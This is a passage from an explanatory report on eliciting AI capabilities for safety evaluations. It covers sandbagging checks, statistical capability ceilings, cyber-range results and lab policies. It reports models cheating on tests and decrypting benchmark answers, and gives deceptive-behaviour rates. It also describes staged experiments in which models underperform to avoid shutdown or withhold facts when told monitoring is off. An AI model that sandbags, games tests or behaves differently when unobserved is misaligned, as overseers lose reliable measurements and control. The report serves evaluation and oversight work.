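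The clearest documented effect of evaluation awareness on capability scores is to raise them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the benchmark's answers. Awareness could also lower a score by discouraging shortcuts. If the scorer in peralice's environment counted cheating as success, adding one sentence could lower Fable 5.2's score by up to 27 points with no change in its skill. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

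As far as anyone has shown, recognising a test mainly changes how a model behaves, and there is little direct evidence that it makes deployed models hide abilities. An evaluator can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. With 200 tasks, if the outcome changes on 20 of them, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a drop of 10 points would be clear but a drop of 3 could be chance.

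### Do deployed models sandbag?

Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate failure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of the model cheating, which is mild evidence against sandbagging because a model that cheats to succeed is trying to raise its score.

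METR's conclusion depends partly on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. For the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the assurances it relied on, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If the second assurance were false, the absence of misaligned reasoning in the model's transcripts would prove little. Cedar's transcripts showed no sign of deliberate underperformance because training had built the underperformance in, so the model didn't need to write out a plan.

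Other searches have also found little. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that hide a goal when they suspect oversight. None of 13 open-weight reasoning models did so reliably, so the researchers had to create examples. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, at first saw a link between GPT-5's awareness of tests and its honest behaviour as clear evidence that the model behaved better because it noticed the test. It withdrew that view in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.5% of cases, against 5.1% for o3. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 did so in 28.4%, which is a reason for caution because evaluators often use such versions for dangerous-capability tests.

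Most of the evidence that models hold back comes from staged situations. Jang and colleagues told models that high scores would lead to shutdown or retraining, and gave them a strategy for underperforming. Accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt said only that the model was in training, most models answered honestly or withheld harmful information out of caution.

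In a variant that is harder to dismiss, twelve models received a neutral prompt and could find information about their training in files. A judge model classified 23% of runs as exploration hacking when the files explained everything, and 18% when they gave the least information. With 240 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, so the extra information may have had little effect. However, the files did present a situation in which scoring well had consequences, which ordinary tests don't spell out.

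Deployed models therefore seem to rarely underperform on purpose to protect their own interests under ordinary test conditions. There is better evidence that models give wrong answers to dangerous questions out of caution, which lowers the scores used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

### Checks in order of access

An evaluator who can only send prompts should read a sample of failures, count refusals and run the matched harmless tasks. It takes little extra work to run the tasks with and without signs of a test, and with the true purpose stated. These checks can expose refusals and crude sandbagging, but a model as well trained as Cedar would probably pass them.

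An evaluator with access to the model's raw reasoning can have another model search every transcript for plans to fail on purpose, and then read the flagged passages. This monitor also needs testing, which the evaluator can do by instructing the new version to underperform on some harmless tasks and counting how many of those runs the monitor catches. A summary is a poor substitute for the raw reasoning because it may leave out the sentence that reveals the plan.

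The next step is to ask the developer for a helpful-only version of the model and have it state in writing whether training suppressed any abilities, penalised suspicious reasoning or used the planned test tasks. METR obtained a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning, under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published post. Readers should know about such conditions.

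If fine-tuning is possible, the evaluator should spend most of the remaining time on it. The blue team spent its first 160 hours on methods that mostly misled it, then ran out of time to train on the task that would have exposed Oak. The evaluator should train the model on at least one correct demonstration of every kind of task in the suite, and train a trusted model the same way to see how much a benign model gains. Reinforcement learning can follow once the model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

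Researchers can also use fine-tuning to test whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. Haroen and colleagues trained models on invented documents so that they would believe a notice saying monitoring was broken. In one test, a model instructed to pursue sales in secret withheld damaging facts from a customer in 11% of runs before this training and 90% after it, when the notice was present. The training often damaged the models' reasoning and required a repair step. Finding no change in behavior also doesn't show that a model isn't hiding anything.

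An evaluator with full access to the weights can also use probes, grafts and noise. These are worth running after the training, mainly to investigate a gain that the evaluator can't explain. Even if the cause remains unclear, the safety decision should use the highest valid score from any of these checks, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can bring out an ability that emerges with one demonstration.

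## Turning test results into a capability ceiling

Even after prompting, scaffolding, training and checks for sandbagging, the highest valid score is still a lower bound on the model's capability. A safety decision needs an upper bound showing that this model version stays below the danger level T within budget B. To set that bound, the evaluator has to allow for each way the score could be too low.

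There are two such ways. Let ŝ be the score in the test, and let s(m, e) now stand for the average that the same configuration would reach over endless runs and similar tasks. Then

C(m, B) − ŝ = [C(m, B) − s(m, e)] + [s(m, e) − ŝ]

The first bracket is the elicitation gap, or elicitation error. The second is sampling error, which comes from chance. Running four times as many tasks halves the typical sampling error but doesn't change the elicitation error. For example, a thousand runs with a broken tool give a very precise estimate, but only of how the model performs with that tool. The confidence interval reported with a score normally covers only sampling error, so a narrow interval can lie far below the ceiling.

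### No successes in thirty runs

Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and always fails. If its true chance of success is p, and the runs are independent, 30 failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the p at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

For other numbers of runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 failures.

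The bound applies only to the configuration tested. If the scaffold ended every run one step before the answer, the true chance of success under that scaffold is zero, so the bound is correct but useless for estimating what the model could do with a better scaffold. The bound also applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who can try 20 times, with a 9.5% chance each time, has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, so 30 failed test runs cannot rule out success by an attacker who keeps trying.

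When runs are spread over several tasks, repeating each task adds less information than the number of runs suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent given each task's length, this should have happened in about 60% of sets. In the extreme case, where a model always gets the same result on the same task, six failed runs on each of five tasks amount to five results, not 30. The upper bound on the model's success rate over similar tasks is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

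### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer's policy sets a capability threshold at 60% on a suite of hacking tasks. The developer's assumed attacker is a skilled team with a month, $50,000 and a stolen copy of the weights. An evaluator improves the elicitation in four stages, each keeping the gains of the last. To avoid selection bias, the evaluator finalizes each configuration on tuning tasks before scoring it on 200 held-out tasks. The upper limit in the table is a one-sided 95% confidence limit, calculated as the score plus 1.645 standard errors.

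| Stage | Score | Upper limit, sampling error only | Room left below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited prompt | 31% | 36.4% | 23.6 points |
| Retuned prompt | 38% | 43.6% | 16.4 points |
| Best scaffold | 52% | 57.8% | 2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 60.8% | none |

The model's capability ceiling is probably at least 20 points above its score with the inherited prompt. An evaluator who stopped at that prompt would correctly report that the model scores about half of what the threshold requires, almost nine standard errors below it, and the rule-out claim would look very safe.

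An evaluator who stops after retuning the prompt reaches much the same conclusion. The upper limit of 43.6% is still well below what the same weights score in a better scaffold, even though the evaluator can say that someone has fixed the slightly outdated prompt they inherited.

An evaluator who allows only for sampling error can still claim that a model scoring 52% is below the 60% threshold, with a remaining margin of 2.2 points. This assumes that no untried elicitation method would raise the score by more than that. After fine-tuning, even this claim fails, although the model has never scored 60%. The evaluator then cannot say whether the model reaches the threshold.

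More tasks would help a little. With 800 held-out tasks and the same 55%, the upper limit falls to 57.9%, which again leaves about two points for elicitation error. Running more tasks cannot establish whether two points are enough.

The gains from one stage to the next were 7, 14 and 3 points. Prompts, scaffolds and training fix different faults, so their gains don't form a series, and the small last gain isn't a sign that the score is levelling off. If every later gain shrank in the same proportion as the drop from 14 to 3, all of them together would add less than one point. But an evaluator who had made a similar assumption one stage earlier, taking the 7 points from prompting as the start of a shrinking series, would have missed the 17 that followed.

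Shrinking gains are more informative within a single method than across methods. If the last ten rewordings added nothing, rewording is probably exhausted, but a better tool may still add a lot. The 3-point gain from fine-tuning is also uncertain. If training changed the outcome on 20 of the 200 tasks, the gain has a standard error of 2.2 points and could be anything from slightly negative to about 7 points. It is also a poor guide to what training can do if the training curve was still rising at the end, or if the same recipe failed to unlock a password-locked copy of the model.

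### A margin for what nobody tried

With M as a margin for elicitation error, the rule-out claim holds if

ŝ + 1.645 × SE + M < T

where SE is the standard error of the score. One way to choose M is to list what the attacker could afford and the evaluator did not do, and to estimate each item from the test's own data. In the example, suppose the last doubling of the token limit added 2 points and the attacker's money covers two more doublings, which makes 4 points. Suppose also that the training curve suggests another 2 points from twice as many demonstrations. That gives M = 6, if the two gains simply add up.

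A list like this leaves out whatever the evaluator did not think of, but past tests can partly fill that gap. For each earlier model version, the evaluator compares the final test score with the best score anyone later got using the same weights and a similar budget. If the gains for three earlier versions were 3, 5 and 11 points, M = 11 is a reasonable choice, since three cases are too few to dismiss the largest as an outlier. This raises the upper limit in the example to about 72%. The evaluator could have ruled out the 60% level only with a score of about 43% or lower.

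A margin applies only to the standard of elicitation it was measured under. The 11-point margin came from tests with good scaffolds and fine-tuning. Adding it to the inherited prompt's 31% gives an upper limit of 47%, which the model later beat by 8 points. Even a 20-point margin would have passed the model at that stage, so a generous margin is a bad substitute for building a proper scaffold.

### Margins for later improvement

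If attackers may hold the weights for years, the budget should include methods that nobody has invented yet. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call such methods post-training enhancements and propose a common unit for them, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with an amount of computation C, the gain from an enhancement is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that performs as well without the enhancement.

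One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Many of their figures are lower bounds of this kind.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training | Running cost, multiple of original |
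|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Cleaned data plus majority voting | over 6 on two science benchmarks, over 2,000 on two in maths | about 10% | over 16 (science), over 64 (maths) |

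To turn such a gain into points, an evaluator needs to know how scores on the suite rise with training computation. Suppose related models in the invented example gain 3 points each time training computation doubles. An enhancement with a gain of 5 would then add 3 × log₂(5), or about 7 points, and one with a gain of 20 would add about 13. Either would raise the fine-tuned model's score from 55% to above the threshold.

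I would treat these as orders of magnitude only.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other papers' results, without running experiments, and say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. They could not tell how far the gains from different enhancements add up, or how the gains change with larger models. An evaluator who has already used prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning would also count some gains twice by adding the estimated gains in full. They propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of ability below the one known to be dangerous.

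Forecasts can also be used to set a margin. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026, described earlier, put intensive elicitation 33 points above ordinary elicitation on a software benchmark and 11 points above it on a hacking benchmark. But such forecasts can quickly turn out too low. In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a human about 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. Longer records don't make forecasts reliable either. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the same data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different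 predictions.

A margin has to cover only the improvement expected before the next test. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound and promises to reassess as techniques change. In the invented example, suppose new methods have been adding a point a month to the scores of older versions with fixed weights. A test result that has to hold for six months then needs 6 extra points of margin. If research doubles in speed, it needs 12, or the next test has to come after three months.

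A twofold speed-up is plausible. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In the study itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR cautions that much of the evidence has several plausible readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The study also concerns progress at only one company, and elicitation methods might not speed up at the same rate.

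### Are margins just guesses?

This calculation is partly guesswork. Untried elicitation methods aren't a random sample, so an 11-point margin can't be treated as a 95% limit. An evaluator who wants a particular answer can also pick the margin that produces it.

But an evaluator who leaves out the margin is also guessing, because that assumes M equals zero. This is a very poor guess, since a new scaffold or a few demonstrations have often raised scores. People can also check a stated margin against later results. If outsiders later gain 15 points where the evaluator allowed 11, the next margin should be larger. Evaluators who set the margin before the final scores come in are much less tempted to choose a convenient one.

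Sometimes a defensible margin is so wide that no realistic score could pass. The test then can't show that the model lacks the ability, and the developer should decide on safeguards as though the model might have it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

### How uneven elicitation distorts a trend

Any forecast from past scores assumes that those scores track ability. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It has nothing to do with how long the model itself works. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

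log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Elicitation affects α just as ability does. Suppose β is 0.5 and a better scaffold doubles the odds of success on every task. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to α and multiplies the horizon by 2.6. Moss gives a doubling time of about four months for the trend, so this scaffold alone would look like about five and a half months of progress.

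According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff try to give each new model a suitable set-up by running it on a small set of development tasks, choosing among scaffolds such as a ReAct loop, Claude Code and Codex, and fixing spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, look for cheating, and check whether the token limit was high enough. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

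That is better than forcing one scaffold on every model, but it can't make elicitation effort equal across models. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and old ones such as GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. If old models keep scores from old methods while new ones get better tools, the trend includes progress in elicitation and overstates the growth in the models' own ability. If METR has two weeks with a new model whose predecessor's scaffold had months of refinement, the trend understates that growth. Both can happen in the same series, and nobody has measured the net effect.

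Considering elicitation alone, a time horizon is a lower bound, like the scores it is calculated from. METR applied the same reasoning to o1-preview in 2024, when it declined to give an upper bound. Other errors can make a horizon too long. METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert takes, because the people it hired lacked the background that someone doing the job would have. Runs in which the model cheats also count as successes if reviewers miss the cheating.

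By early 2026 there were also few tasks left that were hard for the strongest models. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

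The October reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian shows that the scale is uneven. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task was barely harder for a model than a typical three-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the flat region, a small improvement in elicitation can also multiply the horizon. A tester who found a slightly better prompt for a model with a 4-minute horizon might have reported a horizon close to 15 minutes.

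Their estimates were more accurate than the older method's on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy they used, but the improvement was mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results nearly matched METR's published values. The overall trend therefore holds, but comparisons between particular models in the flat region are unreliable.

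METR filled in much of the suite's missing top end in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

That update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer. According to Newsroom America, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. Models designed AI evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

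The low scores on judgement are harder to turn into a ceiling than low scores on coding. No program can grade an evaluation design, so reinforcement learning is difficult and comparing prompts is slow. A count of zero useful designs also sets no upper limit on capability unless the reader knows how many designs there were and how the models were set up. For longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising with human completion time at the same rate as before. It could level off again for tasks that take people more than a day.

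### A ceiling that expired

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, known as cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find.

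AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The zero-success calculation also works in reverse. If a model succeeds 12 times out of 12, its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, with 95% confidence. Anyone who had treated Sol's failures as a ceiling for OpenAI's models in general would have been wrong by at least that much one generation later. A margin for better prompts or scaffolds could not have covered this, because the weights had changed. A ceiling applies to only one model version, so even a new checkpoint under the same product name needs its own test. *Claude Mythos Solves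 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the April range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial range that no model had passed before.

The jump on Zero Energy may not be due entirely to ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off, and no security team was watching. These conditions make the range easier than a real company with the same defences, but they explain the difference between versions only if they differed between them. The error may account for some of the contrast if Sol ran without the head start, but if Sol had it and still failed, the contrast is more striking.

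Scoring by completion also exaggerates differences between models. In a 30-step attack where one failed step ends the run, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 4% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would complete 86%. Sol may have come fairly close to finishing in some runs, and how far it got would be more informative than its score of zero. Its scaffold could also have held it back, as a scaffold did on ARC-AGI-3.

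Still, most of the jump probably reflects ability, because other tests without this setup error also show a gain. On a suite of 226 challenges built on real systems, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap of almost six standard errors. Constantin also reports that on Zero Energy the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The cleanest check would be to correct the error, tune a scaffold for each of the three models, and rerun them all with the same budget.

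### What a saturated test can still show

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Hacking tests now saturate quickly. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations meant to last for years that are "saturated in months". Constantin also quotes a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

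A saturated test doesn't show how far above it the ceiling lies, but it is still good evidence that a model has at least the tested ability. It can also rank models by the time and money they need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, although their success rates were identical. The difference matters for estimating how many attackers could afford such an attack.

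An old, saturated test also helps evaluators catch faults in a new set-up. If a new version fails tasks that its predecessor always solved, the evaluator should suspect the prompt, the scaffold or sandbagging before concluding that the model got worse. The same test can show when weaker or cheaper models, including those with published weights, reach a level that only the leading models had reached before.

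Rebuilding a test with new material can bring a perfect score back below the maximum. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's 100% on ExploitBench became 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. noze treats the gap as a measure of how meaningful the perfect score was. That goes a little too far, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder as well as absent from the training data. For a range like Zero Energy, the evaluator can instead correct the setup error, add defenders who respond to alarms, or lower the token limit, making one change at a time and recording where the model starts to fail.

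## What laboratories and public institutes require of elicitation

A company that sets its own capability thresholds also decides how thoroughly it must search for a model's capabilities before concluding that the model falls below them. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ greatly in how thorough this search must be. METR and AISI have written more practical procedures for evaluators, and lawmakers in Europe and three American states have begun to regulate the companies' testing.

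### Anthropic's disappearing rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. Earlier versions had unusually specific rules on elicitation, but in the current one the word appears only in the change log.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
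| Elicitation effort | 1% of compute | As much as likely attackers would make | "Significant effort" to investigate risks |
| Margin | 6× buffer | Informal estimates of future gains | No set margin |
| Reassessment | 4× effective compute or 3 months of improvements | 4× effective compute or 6 months of improvements | A report every 3 to 6 months, sooner for some models |

Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the training methods. If computation and efficiency both triple, effective compute grows ninefold.

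The old sixfold buffer could leave little room for capabilities that a test had failed to elicit. If a model passed with exactly that buffer and the next test came after a fourfold increase, the remaining margin was a factor of 1.5, whereas the total gain from elicitation is five to twenty times, according to the research that AISI cites. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer and the rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation, but kept the fourfold interval. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature for anyone to say how large a buffer should be.

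The rules that replaced them were vaguer about quantity but still quite demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before this year's rewrite, required evaluators to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and therefore to test models without refusal training. Evaluators also had to do at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following and tool use, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds and expert prompts.

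Anthropic did not always meet its own standard. In 2024, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and it gave this as a reason for lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval is reasonable if the extra time goes into elicitation, but it also delays the discovery of a bad result.

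The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) replaced most fixed requirements with a requirement to provide arguments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to following the recommendations only under certain conditions.

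The current policy describes the attackers. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, they are teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. For automated research, the industry recommendations extend to the most capable states. An evaluator could work out a budget B from these descriptions, but the policy no longer requires anyone to test a model without refusal training, to fine-tune it, or to add a margin of any particular size.

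Anthropic may well still do all of this, but an outsider can no longer point to a rule that a weak test has broken. Expert review can partly make up for that. For example, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. However, the policy guarantees outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review.

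None of the five changes in July concerned elicitation. The most important narrowed the automated-research threshold, so that a constant or slowing rate of progress no longer meets it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has the most explicit elicitation rules of the three. OpenAI aims to approximate the most that the attackers in its threat model could get out of a model. Its evaluators are to use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a variant that almost never refuses. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages severe risks.

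Whether testers must also fine-tune the model depends on what access attackers will have. OpenAI lists the release of weights as one case that calls for fine-tuning, which explains the worst-case training of gpt-oss. A closed model can therefore pass without fine-tuning, on the assumption that nobody steals its weights. A company's claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability then depends on its security as well as its tests.

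OpenAI sets no minimum number of hours or dollars for elicitation. It treats a single round as a lower bound and accounts for the uncertainty, but gives no formula for doing so. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company plans to run cheap "Scalable Evaluations" often and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. The 2025 revision made sandbagging a "Research Category", a capability area that OpenAI studies and develops ways to elicit but that doesn't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking.

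Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The company assesses models against capability thresholds it calls "Critical Capability Levels". According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, the assumed attackers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have low to medium resources. As a margin, the framework sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next scheduled assessment.

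An alert threshold set below the critical level allows for growth in the model between tests, but it makes up for poor elicitation only if the gap between the two levels is wide enough. If the alert is at 50% and the critical level at 60%, a model with a true ability of 61% has crossed both, but it can score 46% on a test that misses 15 points of its ability.

Google has said less about how to elicit. In the February 2025 edition, it promised to use appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations so that tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build with the model. It set no minimum effort and did not require fine-tuning or testing a version without refusal training. None of the six changes that Rijo lists for version 3.1 is specifically about elicitation. The main ones are lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe harm, a merger of misalignment with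 the machine-learning research domain, and stronger recommended security.

In practice, Google does more than those words require. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and others for cybersecurity and manipulation, and its weapons chapter covers deliberate underperformance. Still, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A broad promise to use appropriate scaffolding leaves a lot to that judgement.

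Many companies promise even less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in seven of twelve policies. It counted Anthropic's policy among the seven, but that would be hard to justify from the policy's current text.

### METR's guidelines, step by step

None of the company policies is detailed enough for a new employee to follow in practice. The guidelines that METR (2024) published come much closer. They are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of that improvement first.

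The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, and giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must give the model room to reason, a command line and some way to manage long tasks. The model should be no worse at these basics than the previous generation, so the evaluator can check the new version's set-up by comparing the two.

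Next, the evaluator runs the model on development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them by how easily more work could repair them.

| Failure | Examples | On development tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Refusals, crashed tools, cut-off instructions, giving up with tokens to spare | Repair all of them | Repair and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Tradeoff | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Look for a repair that works on other tasks too, or plan to patch | Leave as a failure, unless the plan was to patch |
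| Real | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea | Make an honest attempt to improve | Normally leave as a failure |

A repair is a tradeoff if it helps on these tasks but might hurt on others. For example, telling the over-careful model to hurry would save tokens on these tasks but cause mistakes on others.

The evaluator continues elicitation until no spurious failures remain and they have done some work on every major type of failure. They may stop earlier if they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. The final run then uses separate test tasks.

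How an evaluator handles spurious failures can change the score a lot. Suppose a model solves 14 of 40 test tasks, or 35%, and 8 of its 26 failures are spurious. Counting all eight as successes raises the score to 55%. If the evaluator instead fixes the causes of those failures and reruns the eight tasks, and the model solves four, the score is 45%. The first method is quick and errs towards caution, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway, so it makes sense to start there. If 55% is safely below the threshold, the reruns are unnecessary.

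METR also lists warning signs. Scores that vary widely across runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a fault in the task or the elicitation, as do failures on easy tasks. A much better score on the development tasks than on the test may mean that the set-up has become too specialised to the development tasks. METR regards it as evidence of gaming if excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score. This is a good rule because an evaluator under pressure to clear a model can easily think of reasons to discard its successes.

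The evaluator should apply the whole procedure to a well-understood reference model before relying on the result. METR also suggests trying it on a password-locked model, but does not require this.

The last step is a report that explains every failed run. In it, the evaluators also state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, and someone compares the projection with what the model actually did.

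METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as somewhat informed guesses. A failure that looks real with one set of tools can also become spurious with the next, so evaluators need to sort the old failures again for each new version. In 2024, METR gave the difficulty of compressing a long task into the context window as an example of a real failure. Two years later, a setting that summarises old history helped to nearly triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

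### The UK institute's protocol

AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute runs elicitation experiments. AISI had found that existing methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, which is also the problem with inherited prompts.

Its protocol is a three-part checklist. The scientific part requires researchers to establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot, and guard against leaked answers and differences between the tasks they tune on and those they test on. Another part covers how to elicit capabilities. It requires researchers to fix egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help.

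Researchers also keep shared records of failed techniques as well as successful ones, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. These records need careful reading when a new version arrives, because a technique that failed on the old version may still work on the new one.

AISI imitates attackers with different skills and resources, so one model could receive several scores. A large gap between the novice and expert scores would show that the danger depends on a skill few people have, at least until someone publishes a good scaffold that novices could use.

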